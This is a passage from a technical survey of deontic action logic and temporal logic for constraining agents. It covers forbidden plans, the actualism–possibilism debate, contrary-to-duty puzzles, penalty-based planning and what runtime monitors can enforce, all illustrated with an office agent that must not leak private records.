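A plan can be forbidden without its first step being forbidden. In Clear, F(r;s) is true but F(r) is false, because reading alone doesn't lead to a violation. The other definitions of prohibition give the same result. In van der Meyden's logic, the only red arrow in the only run of r;s is the sending. In Ju and van Eijck's logic, the only bad state on the trace is the last one, after the sending.

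Some logics do draw conclusions about the parts. Kulicki and Trypuz, in *How to build a deontic action logic*, list two candidate laws, of which they credit the first to Prisacariu and Schneider's logic for contracts:

- F(α;β) implies F(α) and F(β).
- F(α;β) implies F(α) or F(β).

Both laws fail in Clear, where r;s is forbidden but neither reading nor sending is. A company that adopted the "and" version could forbid the sequence only by forbidding both acts outright, and one that adopted the "or" version would still have to forbid one of them. The laws suit rules under which only single acts are ever wrong, but not rules against combinations, such as the one against giving one daughter £1 and the other £10. The "or" version becomes much more plausible if we test F(β) after α instead of before it. Ju and van Eijck's theorem for single acts, F(a;β) = [a](V or F(β)), has roughly this form.

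### Four rules for the first step

The company may still want to forbid reading in some circumstances, before only one act separates the agent from a leak. It could choose among four rules for r;s:

- The *completion rule* forbids only the step that completes the plan. The agent may read, but it may not send from Exposed.
- The *dead-end rule* also forbids the first step if no lawful way to continue would remain.
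- The *prediction rule* also forbids the first step if the agent would in fact go on to complete the plan.
- The *intention rule* also forbids the first step if the agent takes it intending to complete the plan.

The equation F(r;s) = [r]F(s) already provides the completion rule. A monitor can enforce the rule by tracking whether the agent is in Exposed, but it has only one chance to stop each leak.

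To apply the dead-end rule, a program starts with all the states where V is false. It removes every state in which every available act could lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The agent may then take a step only if all the step's possible outcomes lie in the remaining set. In the office diagram, Clear and Exposed both remain, because an agent in Exposed can obtain consent or save a draft, so the agent may read.

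Now suppose the agent owes a supplier a reply by five o'clock, and nobody can reach the customer for consent until tomorrow. If the agent reads the record, it must either reply and leak the contents or miss the deadline. The dead-end rule therefore forbids reading the record, although the agent could have replied lawfully without reading it. The verdict can also depend on whether stopping counts as a way to continue, as in the earlier example a;(a∪b), where every second act was forbidden.

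The four rules give these verdicts on reading in Clear:

| Situation | Completion rule | Dead-end rule | Prediction rule | Intention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would obtain consent before sending, as it intends | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The agent intends to obtain consent but would forget and send | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| The agent intends to send at once, but a filter would block the message | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
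| A reply is due, the customer is out of reach, and the agent would miss the deadline without leaking | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The intention rule catches attempts that would fail, but it misses an agent that decides to send only after it has read the record. To enforce it, the company needs access to the agent's plan and some assurance that the agent acts on that plan. (Claßen and Delgrande also give intention a role, in their account of second-best rules.)

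The prediction rule needs a forecast of the agent's own later choices. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such a forecast should affect what an agent ought to do now.

### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses a case that Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, introduced in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely fail to write it.

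PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the general pattern. Someone can do a thing well, do it badly or not do it. Doing it well is best and doing it badly is worst, but if she did it, she would do it badly.

*Actualists* conclude that Procrastinate ought to decline:

1. What an agent ought to do now depends on what would happen if she did each of the things she can do now.
2. If Procrastinate agreed, she would not review the paper, and the student would get no offer.
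3. If she declined, the student would get a second-rate offer.
4. A second-rate offer is better than none, so she ought to decline.

The main objection is that the first premise lets Procrastinate escape a duty merely because she is disposed to behave badly, even if she would do the job badly because she intends to. Actualists reply that ignoring what she would do has consequences too bad to accept, since agreeing is also part of the worst course open to her, and that is the course she would follow.

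*Possibilists* conclude that she ought to agree:

1. An agent ought to carry out the best course of action that she can.
2. The best course that Procrastinate can carry out is to agree and review the paper.
3. Anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.
4. So she ought to agree.

The main objection is that if Procrastinate agreed, as the conclusion requires, the worst outcome would follow. The possibilist verdict stays the same even if the student's life is at stake. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional duty to agree and review the paper, but also a conditional duty to decline, given that she would not review it.

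The two sides disagree about whether, when she decides, Procrastinate may treat her own later failure as a fixed fact, like the weather. They can still agree about what she is able to do.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept the possibilist's first two premises and reject the third. On their view, Procrastinate ought to agree and review the paper when the options are longer courses of action, but she ought to decline when the options are just agreeing and declining. She can't do both, which seems to refute their view, especially since they hold that an ethical theory should never make it impossible to do everything one ought.

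*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer. Procrastinate ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she agreed. If she did agree and write it, this would not be true, and she would have had no duty to decline. So she can fulfil all her duties by agreeing and writing the review.

Meyer's logic is incompatible with this position. One of its theorems is O(α;β) = O(α) ∧ [α]O(β), so a duty to carry out a sequence implies a duty to take its first step. This is the possibilist's third premise applied to plans.

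### The case for a forbidden plan

The office agent can be in Procrastinate's situation. Suppose its best course is to read the record, obtain consent and then send it. The second best is not to read the record, which leaves the task undone, and the worst is to read it and send it without consent. The agent could obtain consent after reading the record, but if it read the record, it would send it at once.

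An actualist would say that the agent ought not to read, which is also the result under the prediction rule. A possibilist looks at what the agent could do after reading. The dead-end rule applies the same idea to prohibitions by allowing the agent to read as long as it could still continue lawfully. If the agent also has a duty to do the best it can, a possibilist would go further and require it to read.

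The objection about escaping duties is weaker in the agent's case. Procrastinate's bad disposition frees her from a duty, whereas the agent's takes away a permission, and few people would call that too lenient. But if someone has assigned the agent a task that requires reading, the prediction rule excuses a careless agent from work that a careful one would have to do.

The objection about the worst outcome applies unchanged to the dead-end rule, because the rule lets the agent read even when reading will lead to a leak. A possibilist can again reply that the agent has a conditional duty not to read, given that it would send.

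The dispute matters less for a supervisor. Suppose a friend knows that Procrastinate would not write the review. It seems the friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, and critics use this against possibilism. But possibilists can agree about the advice, because the friend must also do the best she can, and she can't make Procrastinate write. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. Similarly, a company deciding whether to open a record to the agent can treat the agent's later choice as a fact, so it may refuse access on either view.

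The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a harder case for actualists, in which a murderer could refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he killed nobody today, however, he would kill ten people tomorrow, whereas killing one person today would lead him to kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

Suppose an agent would leak ten records tomorrow unless it leaked one today. The prediction rule doesn't permit today's leak, since it only adds prohibitions to those in the completion rule. But if the company applies the prediction rule to every forbidden plan, it also forbids every lawful act available today, because ten leaks would follow each one.

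The company can avoid this by comparing lawful first steps only with each other. It would forbid a step if that step would lead to a violation that another lawful step would avoid. All of today's lawful acts lead to the same ten leaks, so the agent may do any of them today, and the completion rule forbids each leak tomorrow.

*Securitism*, a family of views between actualism and possibilism, treats a later choice as fixed only if the agent can't settle it now. Suppose Procrastinate would fail to write because she would agree to write while intending to break her promise. She ought to agree and sincerely decide to write if that decision would be effective, but decline if she would fail to write whatever she decided today. For the office agent, the answer depends on whether a decision to obtain consent would still guide it after it has read the record, so an agent that may lose its instructions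 halfway through a task should not start.

Critics object that securitism still excuses people for their bad dispositions and can require terrible acts. In a case based on one by Jacob Ross, Sally will be kidnapped and corrupted through no fault of her own. The best she can ensure now is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, although when the time comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Douglas Portmore's version of securitism now prescribes that she kill the one person in five years, but will forbid the killing when the time comes. Ross therefore requires Sally to do the best she can at every moment, including the later one. Similarly, the completion rule in the office case still forbids sending from Exposed, whatever the company expected when it allowed the reading.

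### Predicting later choices or holding to a plan

Decision theorists ask a similar question about agents whose preferences change during a plan. Suppose that at the start the office agent assigns these scores:

- read, obtain consent, send: 8
- don't read: 5
- read, send: −100

After reading, however, the agent is short of time and rates sending at once at 10 and obtaining consent first at 8. A *naive* agent plans to read and then obtain consent, which originally scored 8, but it reconsiders in Exposed and leaks the record. A *sophisticated* agent works backwards. It predicts that it would send at once from Exposed, so it scores reading at −100 and doesn't read. A *resolute* agent reads and then obtains consent because that was its plan, even though it now prefers sending at once. By the original scores, the sophisticated agent gets 5 and the resolute agent gets 8.

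Sophisticated choice resembles actualism because it treats the agent's later choices as facts to plan around. Resolute choice, however, differs from possibilism. A resolute agent would obtain consent, so actualists also approve of it reading the record. Actualists and possibilists disagree about agents that could keep to the plan but won't. If such an agent believes it is resolute, it ends up like the naive agent. A company that relies on an agent's resolve therefore needs evidence of what the agent does in Exposed, where keeping to the plan has become unattractive.

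Christopher Woodard uses a case about self-interest to argue against possibilism. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but she is afraid of flying and would not board. It seems obvious that she shouldn't waste her money on the ticket. If so, possibilists have to explain why her later choice matters here but Procrastinate's doesn't. Michael Zimmerman replies that the cases are alike because both depend on what the agent can control. This removes the asymmetry but implies that Smith ought to buy the ticket. Intuitions about such cases are mixed, so the literature on rational choice doesn't settle the matter.

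All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do. *Probabilism*, a 2023 paper, instead offers a solution to the dispute that accommodates an open future. A company usually has only a probability anyway, perhaps from test runs. Let p be the probability that the agent will send at once after reading, and assume that otherwise it will obtain consent first. With the original scores, reading is better than not reading on average if

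8(1 − p) − 100p > 5,

which means p < 3/108, or about 2.8%. An agent that leaks in one run out of a hundred may read under this version of the prediction rule, and one that leaks in five may not. The result depends heavily on the score for a leak. If a leak scores −1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

### Plans that the agent can only partly carry out

Sometimes an agent takes the first step of a plan and then finds that it can't take the next one. Kulicki and Trypuz (2015), in *Completely and partially executable sequences of actions in deontic context*, derive the norms for a sequence from the norms for its individual steps. They also formalize failed attempts to carry out a sequence and assess them normatively.

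The office example shows why failed attempts need separate treatment. Suppose the mail server is sometimes down, so an agent that attempts r;s from Clear either ends in Breach or stops in Exposed with the message unsent. Ordinary dynamic logic counts only completed runs, so [r;s]V is true and the plan is forbidden. If the company also counted the failed run as a way of doing r;s, [r;s]V would be false, because V is false in Exposed. The plan would then be weakly permitted merely because it might fail. It would still be forbidden under the stricter prohibition F′, which applies if at least one way of doing the plan ends in a violation.

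A test for strong permission that ignores failed runs can permit a plan that leads to a violation. Suppose an agent's plan is to move a client's money by withdrawing it from one account and paying it into another, and it is a violation if the money is in neither account when the agent stops. Every completed run ends without a violation, so [α]not-V is true and the plan has strong permission. But if the second bank rejects the payment, the agent stops with the money in neither account. To prevent this, the company has to check the state after each step at which the plan could fail, or require that the agent have a way to return the money before it makes the withdrawal.

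## Second-best rules for when a prohibition is broken

The company would prefer no leak, but once the office agent has leaked a private record, the company will want the agent to unsend the message. A contrary-to-duty rule applies in cases like this, when the agent breaks, or is going to break, another rule. Such a rule requires ranking courses of action that all break some rule, which a division into forbidden and permitted courses can't do.

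### Gentle murder and the neighbour

Two old puzzles show how standard deontic logic fails here. James Forrester published the first in 1984:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If he murders him anyway, he ought to do it gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.

The sentences seem consistent. If m stands for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently", they become O(not-m), m → O(g), and m. The second and third together imply O(g). A gentle murder is a murder, so g implies m. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so O(m) holds and Smith ought to murder Jones. This contradicts the first sentence.

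Writing the second sentence as O(m → g) avoids the contradiction but makes the sentence useless. Smith murders nobody in the acceptable worlds, so m → g is true in all of them, and O(m → g) is therefore true. O(m → not-g), the rule that Smith ought to murder Jones brutally if he murders him, is true for the same reason.

Claßen and Delgrande give a harmless example with the same structure, in which a household robot should leave a precious vase alone, but should handle it carefully if it has to move it.

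Roderick Chisholm's puzzle of 1963 adds an order in time:

1. You ought to help your neighbour.
2. If you help, you ought to tell him that you are coming.
3. If you don't help, you ought not to tell him that you are coming.
4. You don't help.

With h for helping and t for telling, the first and last sentences are O(h) and not-h. The two conditional sentences can each have the "ought" outside or inside, and every combination goes wrong:

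- Suppose the second is O(h → t) and the third is not-h → O(not-t). Then O(h) and O(h → t) give O(t), while not-h gives O(not-t), a contradiction.
- If the second is h → O(t), it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false first half is true.
- If the third is O(not-h → not-t), it follows from the first, because the conditional is true wherever you help.

The original sentences neither contradict nor imply one another, so none of these translations is right. Bengt Hansson and later logicians concluded that such rules need a two-place obligation, O(t/h), read as "given that you help, you ought to tell". O(t/h) is true if you tell in the best of the worlds where you help, even if those worlds are not the best overall.

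### Chisholm's case in Meyer's logic

The puzzle is easy to solve in dynamic logic if telling comes after helping. The three rules are then O(h), [h]O(t) and [not-h]O(not-t). The duty to tell holds only in states that the agent reaches by helping, and the duty not to tell holds only in states that it reaches by doing something else, so the agent never has both duties at once.

But the neighbour needs to hear in advance, and [h]O(t) imposes the duty to tell only after the help has arrived. In the 1990s, Meyer, Dignum and Wieringa therefore used a separate violation constant for each rule. Claßen and Delgrande restate their version:

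- O₁(h): if the agent doesn't help, V₁ becomes true.
- F₂(not-t;h): if it helps without having told, V₂ becomes true.
- F₃(t;not-h): if it tells and then doesn't help, V₃ becomes true.

Violations persist, so the constants record everything that has gone wrong. Let x be some unrelated act. The formulas then require these violations:

| Course of action | Violations |
|---|---|
| help, x | none |
| tell, help | V₁ |
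| x, x | V₁ |
| x, help | V₁, V₂ |
| tell, x | V₁, V₃ |

Claßen and Delgrande also list V₂ for the last course, but an agent that tells first can't break the second rule. Under Chisholm's sentences, the agent should tell and then help, but this does no better than ignoring the neighbour, because O₁(h) requires help as the very next act and an agent that tells first helps too late. Helping immediately without telling breaks no rule.

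A designer can repair this example by hand by adding the formula F₁(U;not-h), where U is any act, which requires the agent to help at the second step. Telling and then helping then violates no rule. The designer still has to decide whether V₁ alone is better or worse than V₂ alone. With n rules there are 2ⁿ sets of violations to compare, and Claßen and Delgrande object that someone has to state the preferences among them explicitly. They also quote Meyer and his colleagues as admitting that a version closer to the ordinary wording would need a logic that can reason backward in time.

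### Ranks from default rules

In 2020, Claßen and Delgrande proposed computing the preferences from the rules themselves. They write actions as programs in GOLOG, an agent programming language based on the situation calculus. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to δ ought to do γ. An act can have aspects such as "gently", and adding aspects makes the act more specific.

The rules are defaults, so they can have exceptions. An act complies with δ ⇒ γ if it is not a way of doing δ or if it is a way of doing γ. The ranking then proceeds in rounds:

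1. Start with all the rules. Whatever complies with all of them gets rank 0.
2. Keep a rule only if no act can meet its condition while complying with every rule in the current set. Such a rule is *exceptional*.
3. Among the acts without a rank, those that comply with all the rules kept get the next rank.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. When no rules are left, everything that remains gets the next rank.

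Forrester's case has two rules, "in any case, don't murder" and "if you murder, do it gently". Any act other than murder complies with both and gets rank 0. Nobody can murder while complying with the first rule, so the second rule is exceptional and stays. Gentle murder complies with the second rule and gets rank 1. In the next round, that rule drops out because gentle murder meets its condition and complies with it. Any other murder gets rank 2.

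Claßen and Delgrande avoid Forrester's contradiction by defining γ as obligatory given δ if the ways of doing γ are exactly the best ways of doing δ. Given murder, gentle murder is obligatory but murder itself is not, because some ways of murdering are not among the best. The logical consequences of an obligation are therefore not always obligatory, so the step from O(g) to O(m) fails.

For Chisholm's case, Claßen and Delgrande add two kinds of rule, for what the agent ought to do immediately after or immediately before another act. The rules now apply to pairs of consecutive acts:

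- After any act, help.
- Before helping, tell.
- Before any act other than helping, don't tell.

Only "tell, help" complies with all three rules, so it gets rank 0. Because the agent helps in this pair, the third rule's condition isn't met, and that rule stays for the next round. Every pair that doesn't begin with telling complies with the third rule and gets rank 1. Telling and then not helping gets rank 2.

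| Course of action | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| tell, then help | none | 0 |
| don't tell, then help | the second | 1 |
| don't tell, don't help | the first | 1 |
| tell, then don't help | the first and third | 2 |

Helping unannounced therefore ranks equally with staying at home and saying nothing. Most people would rank helping higher, because they would take the duty to help to be the main one and the duty to tell to be a courtesy. A neighbour with a leaking roof would rather have a surprise visit than none. The tie is still defensible, because each course breaks one rule and Chisholm's sentences don't state which rule matters more. But it has practical consequences, since a planner that ranks two courses equally will usually take the one that requires less effort, and staying at home requires less effort than mending a roof.

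The company can break the tie with a fourth rule: "after any act other than telling, help". This rule has an effect even though the first rule already requires help after every act. It is exceptional, because an agent that doesn't tell can't comply with the first three rules together, so it stays in the second round, where the first rule no longer counts. Helping unannounced now gets rank 1, neither telling nor helping gets rank 2, and the false promise gets rank 3. The method can therefore express the usual view, but only if someone notices the tie.

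### Ranks as a cost

An ordinary planner doesn't understand default rules, but it can minimise a number. Claßen and Delgrande therefore compile the ranks into the description of the domain that the planner already uses. They add a quantity called *ideal*, which starts at 0, and a quantity called *bad*, which gives the cost of each act. After every act,

new value of ideal = old value of ideal + bad(act).

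In Forrester's case, *bad* is 0 for any act but murder, 1 for a gentle murder and 2 for any other murder. In Chisholm's case, *bad* also depends on the previous act, so the compiled description includes a yes-or-no fact that is true if the agent has just told the neighbour. If it is true, *bad* is 0 for helping and 2 for any other act. Otherwise, *bad* is 1 for every act. The company does all this once, in advance, and the planner then searches for a plan with the lowest final value of *ideal*.

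Claßen and Delgrande add up the penalties for the acts in a plan because they want the agent to choose a plan that violates as few rules as possible from start to finish. If the planner looked only at the worst act in a plan, an agent that had committed one violation would have no reason to avoid another of the same rank. The sum can never fall, so later good deeds don't erase a violation.

This can still give the agent a reason to repair damage. Suppose the company has two rules: "after reading, don't send" and "after sending from Exposed, unsend". If the agent reads, sends and unsends, only its first pair of acts breaks a rule, and the total is 1. If it saves a draft instead of unsending, both pairs break a rule and the total is 2. If it reads, obtains consent and then sends, the total is 0.

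However, a rank is only a position in an order, and adding ranks treats them as amounts. Two gentle murders, ranked 1 each, would add up to 2 and count as being as bad as one brutal murder, ranked 2. Forrester's sentences don't support that equivalence.

Addition can also favour plans that repeat a duty the agent should fulfil only once. The rule "after any act, help" applies again after the agent has helped, so the four-act plan "tell, help, tell, help" has a total of 2, while "tell, help" followed by two unrelated acts has a total of 3. (Both totals include 1 for the first act, because the agent has not yet told the neighbour anything.) A planner would send the agent back to a neighbour who no longer needs anything. Adding the condition "if the neighbour still needs help" would prevent this, but Claßen and Delgrande's conditions for ensuring a correct compilation exclude rules that test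 changing facts.

### Compliant acts that rank badly

The 2020 system negates only single steps, and its temporal rules cover only adjacent acts, so a leak after a saved draft adds nothing to the total.

The ranking can also penalise an agent that has broken no rule. Claßen and Delgrande's example has two rules: "when eating, don't use your hands" and "when eating pizza, use your hands". The ranks are:

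- 0 for not eating, or for eating something other than pizza without using one's hands
- 1 for eating pizza with one's hands
- 2 for eating pizza without using one's hands, or anything else with them

The second rule correctly overrides the first for pizza. But eating pizza properly still ranks worse than eating something else, so the agent ought not to eat pizza at all.

Claßen and Delgrande trace this to their ranking method, rational closure, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal. The result is sensible for that purpose, since if birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, penguins are unusual birds. But an exception to a rule of conduct needn't be bad. Suppose an office agent should normally write to outsiders without attachments, but should attach the ledger when it writes to the auditor. These ranks would always give the agent a reason not to write to the auditor.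 Claßen and Delgrande leave it to later work to adapt the framework to other kinds of conditional reasoning.

The same ranks do make sense in Forrester's case, where the exception is a wrong. Both cases have a general rule and a more specific one that conflicts with it, and the method can't distinguish an authorised exception from a second-best response to a violation. A company that uses the method has to check the ranks of its authorised exceptions by hand.

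### Looking further ahead

In 2021, Claßen and Delgrande lifted both restrictions on length. The new version uses Meyer's laws to negate whole programs, and its rules can refer to what the agent will do within k steps. For k = 3, "within k steps, help" covers helping as the first, second or third act. Chisholm's rules become:

- In any case, help within k steps.
- If you will help within k steps, tell now.
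- If you will not help within k steps, don't tell now.

A course gets rank 0 if the agent tells now and helps within k steps, rank 1 if it doesn't tell now, and rank 2 if it tells now but doesn't help within k steps. With k = 2, this is the earlier ranking. With k = 3, a course in which the agent tells, saves a draft and then helps also gets rank 0.

Claßen and Delgrande describe this as a simple notion of intention. It depends only on what the agent will actually do, so an agent that intends to help but gets stuck in traffic is treated the same as one that never intended to go. This works for a planner, which compares complete plans before the agent acts. A monitor watching the agent would have to wait up to k steps to determine whether the announcement was honest.

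The extension still applies the rules afresh at each step and adds up the ranks. In the sequence "tell, save a draft, help", the agent is about to help when it saves the draft, so the second rule requires it to tell the neighbour again. "Tell, tell, help" therefore gets a better total. Claßen and Delgrande regard counting acts as crude and suggest deadlines such as "before it starts raining".

### Reparations in a contract

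Contracts usually state what a party owes if it breaches them. *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts* (Prisacariu and Schneider, 2011) builds this into the operators of its contract language, CL. O_C(α) is a duty to do α, and F_C(α) is a prohibition on α. In both, C is a *reparation*, a clause that takes effect if the duty or prohibition is violated. Duties and prohibitions have separate reparations because CL doesn't define either in terms of the other.

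Reparations for breaking a duty and for breaking a prohibition also fall due at different times. If an agent has a duty to read, obtain consent and send, the reparation is due as soon as it departs from that sequence, for example by saving a draft after reading. If a sequence is forbidden, the reparation is due only once the agent has completed it.

A reparation can have a reparation of its own. The company could forbid sending from Exposed, require the agent to unsend if it sends anyway, and require it to notify the customer if it fails to unsend. The agent must never violate a duty or prohibition that has no reparation, because that breaks the whole contract. Duties in CL are immediate, so the agent must unsend in the next step; temporal logics can allow more time for compensation.

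A company should be careful about forbidding a sequence directly in CL. Prisacariu and Schneider prove that F_C(r;s) is equivalent to combining a prohibition on reading, whose reparation requires nothing, with a prohibition on sending after reading, whose reparation is C. They call the first prohibition irrelevant in practice because it imposes no restriction. But in CL nothing can be both permitted and forbidden, so a contract that expressly permits reading would contradict F_C(r;s). The company can avoid this by writing [r]F_C(s), which forbids only sending after reading. In Meyer's logic the two formulas are equivalent.

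The second form can also cover drafts. CL allows repetition inside the brackets of dynamic logic, though not inside a duty or prohibition. The company can therefore write [r;d*]F_C(s), where d is any act except obtaining consent.

Prisacariu and Schneider use the easy version of Chisholm's case, in which telling comes second, so the duty not to tell is the reparation for not going. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't capture the wording of the traditional puzzles. A reparation always follows the violation, so it can't govern what the agent should have done beforehand. It also can't govern the manner of the violation, as "gently" does.

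CL also does not rank obeying a prohibition above breaking it and then making the reparation. If an agent leaks a record and then unsends the message, it has done what the contract requires after a leak. An agent that only tries to end up with no outstanding duties could therefore plan to leak the record and unsend the message afterwards.

### Planning with penalties

Experts can set a penalty for each rule as an alternative to deriving ranks. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) do this for agents that may have to break some rules to reach an important goal, such as a rescue. They extend AOPL, Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo's language for stating which acts are permitted or obligatory under which conditions. Each prohibition or obligation can carry penalty points. A program translates the rules for a solver, which adds up the points for each plan and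 looks for the best plan.

Their main example is a self-driving car in a small town with fourteen locations. Most penalties run from 1 to 3 points, and speeding costs more the further the car exceeds the limit. The controller chooses between two modes. In an emergency, the planner minimises travel time first and penalties second, and otherwise it does the reverse. On one journey the two modes give these plans:

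| Mode | Plan | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | four drives, through a "Do not enter" road and speeding on every stretch | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | five drives within the rules and a stop for a school bus | 0 | 67 |

In the emergency plan, the first drive breaks two rules and incurs 3 points for each. An earlier system by Harders and Inclezan ignored the rules in its risky mode and chose the plan with the fewest acts, so it couldn't distinguish a minor offence from a serious one. The points also let an auditor see which rules the agent broke and how many points each breach incurred.

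In Chisholm's case, a designer could use such penalties to break the tie directly. If the penalty is 3 points for not helping, 1 for helping unannounced and a further 2 for a false promise, then the total is 0 for telling and helping, 1 for helping unannounced, 3 for doing neither and 5 for telling and staying at home. Somebody has to make and defend the judgement behind these numbers, since the sentences leave it out. But the designer needs only one number for each rule, whereas Meyer's constants required placing a set of violations for every combination of rules.

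AOPL can also deal with a leak without a special operator. The company would forbid sending in Exposed and require unsending while a leak is in place, with penalty points for breaking either rule. In this system, the agent incurs an obligation's penalty at every step at which the obligation applies and the agent doesn't comply, so it has a reason to repair the leak promptly. The conditions refer to the current state, so the designer has to include facts such as "exposed" and "leaked" in the description of the office.

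The search can take longer. Tummala and Inclezan report average times of about 3.6 to 5.5 seconds per traffic scenario with six possible driving speeds, and about 13 to 19 seconds with eleven. The earlier system took less than two seconds for each scenario, but it didn't optimise driving speed. In their other test domain, a building with locked doors, the new system was faster.

The order of priorities matters more than the individual numbers. In emergency mode, saving a single unit of time justifies any number of ordinary penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan mention a more moderate mode, which sets a maximum travel time and minimises penalties within it. Because no saving of time should justify harming people, they also give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of 50 points and add a constraint that rejects every plan containing such a penalty. The car then stops for pedestrians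 even in an emergency, whereas the earlier system drove on.

Under a hard constraint of this kind, the planner returns nothing if every plan that reaches the goal harms someone. That is right if the car can stay where it is. For cases like the trolley problem, in which every option harms someone, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise harmful acts before anything else. A company must likewise choose whether an agent that can't finish a task without a leak should give up the task or finish it with as few leaks as possible.

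## Prohibitions on whole histories in temporal logic

Tummala and Inclezan's penalties depend on the current state, whereas a rule in temporal logic applies to the whole trace. A program can compute from the rule what a monitor has to store.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, describes one trace at a time. A formula is true or false at each step of the trace. Assume that the office agent does exactly one act per step, so that r is true at the steps where it reads a private record and false at all others. With ¬ for "not", the main operators are:

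- Gφ: φ is true at this step and at every later one.
- ◇φ: φ is true at this step or at some later one. (Most texts write F for this, but here F means "forbidden".)
- φ W ψ, "weak until": φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

The office rule is then:

G(r → (¬s W c))

Whenever the agent reads, it must not send until it obtains consent. An agent that reads and never obtains consent still complies, as long as it never sends. The stronger operator, plain "until", also requires its second condition to become true at some point, so the agent would have to obtain consent after every reading.

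If the agent could do several acts in one step, the formula would allow consent to arrive in the same step as the message. To require earlier consent, a company can replace c with (c and ¬s).

Pnueli's logic uses infinite traces, but an office task ends. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for finite traces called LTLf. The office rule works the same way in both versions, but some formulas change their meaning. For example, G◇c requires the agent to obtain consent infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it only requires the last act to be obtaining consent.

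LDLf extends LTLf with the regular plans of dynamic logic, so the company could also forbid U*;r;d*;s directly, where U is any act and d is any act except consent. LDLf can express some rules that LTLf can't, such as one that lets the agent send only after an even number of readings.

A program can turn any LTLf formula into a finite automaton that reads a trace one act at a time. For the office rule, the automaton only has to keep track of what the formula still requires of the rest of the trace. Call the rule φ:

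| State and what it still requires | read | send | obtain consent | save a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: φ | Exposed | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Exposed: φ and (¬s W c) | Exposed | Breach | Clear | Exposed |
| Breach: nothing can satisfy the rule | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Both of the following traces start in Clear:

- If the agent reads, saves a draft, obtains consent and sends, the automaton goes through Exposed, Exposed, Clear and Clear. The trace complies.
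- If the agent obtains consent, reads, saves a draft and sends, the automaton goes through Clear, Exposed, Exposed and Breach. The early consent doesn't help.

These are the states of the office diagram, but nobody had to draw them. This prevents the earlier mistake, in which a developer used the Exposed state to record only that the last act was a reading.

The automaton also never leaves Breach, because the agent still sent the message even if it later unsends it. As with a permanent V, the company therefore needs a separate rule for repairs, and it must restart the automaton to detect a second leak.

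### Forbidden traces and required traces

An LTL formula divides complete traces into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Forbidding a set of traces is therefore the same as requiring a trace outside the set. For the office rule, the forbidden traces are those that satisfy

◇(r and (¬c until s)).

The disputes about action negation don't arise in LTL, because ¬¬φ is always equivalent to φ. In Ju and van Eijck's logic, reading and then saving drafts forever counted neither as carrying out the forbidden plan nor as doing something else, but in LTL that trace complies with the prohibition.

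*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) treats prohibitions and obligations as definable in terms of each other, and writes each norm in whichever form seems more natural. For example, it writes "Don't empty the apple orchard" as a prohibition and "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" as an obligation.

For someone who has to enforce the rules, a different distinction matters more:

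- A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a finite initial part such that every trace beginning with that part also breaks it.
- A rule is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

The office rule is a safety property because once the agent has sent a message from Exposed, no continuation can make the trace comply. A duty to obtain consent eventually after every reading, G(r → ◇c), is a liveness property because however long the agent has delayed, it could still obtain consent at the next step.

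Some rules combine the two. "φ until ψ" is equivalent to (φ W ψ) and ◇ψ, so the office rule with the stronger "until" is the original prohibition plus a duty to obtain consent eventually.

A prohibition on a plan is a safety property if the agent completes the plan in finitely many steps. "Never read a record and then go forever without consent" is worded as a prohibition, but it is equivalent to G(r → ◇c), which is not a safety property.

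### What a monitor can prevent by blocking

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), determined which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a system and stop it before a forbidden step. (He is not the Schneider who co-designed the contract language CL.) Such a monitor sees only the trace so far, which imposes three conditions on the rule:

- Whether a trace complies must not depend on what the system would have done in other runs.
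- If a finite trace breaks the rule, no continuation of it may comply, because the system might stop at that point.
- Every trace that breaks the rule must already break it after finitely many steps.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. Schneider's first example is almost the office rule. His automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and one for "file read", and no message can be sent in the second. Adding a transition from the second state back to the first when consent is given turns it into the office rule.

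The first condition excludes some rules that a company may care about more than the office rule, such as a rule that messages reveal nothing about private records. Whether a message reveals something about a record depends on whether the agent would have sent a different message if the record had been different, and a single trace can't show this. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent such flows of information enforce a stricter rule. The office rule is an example, since an agent in Exposed may not even send a message about lunch.

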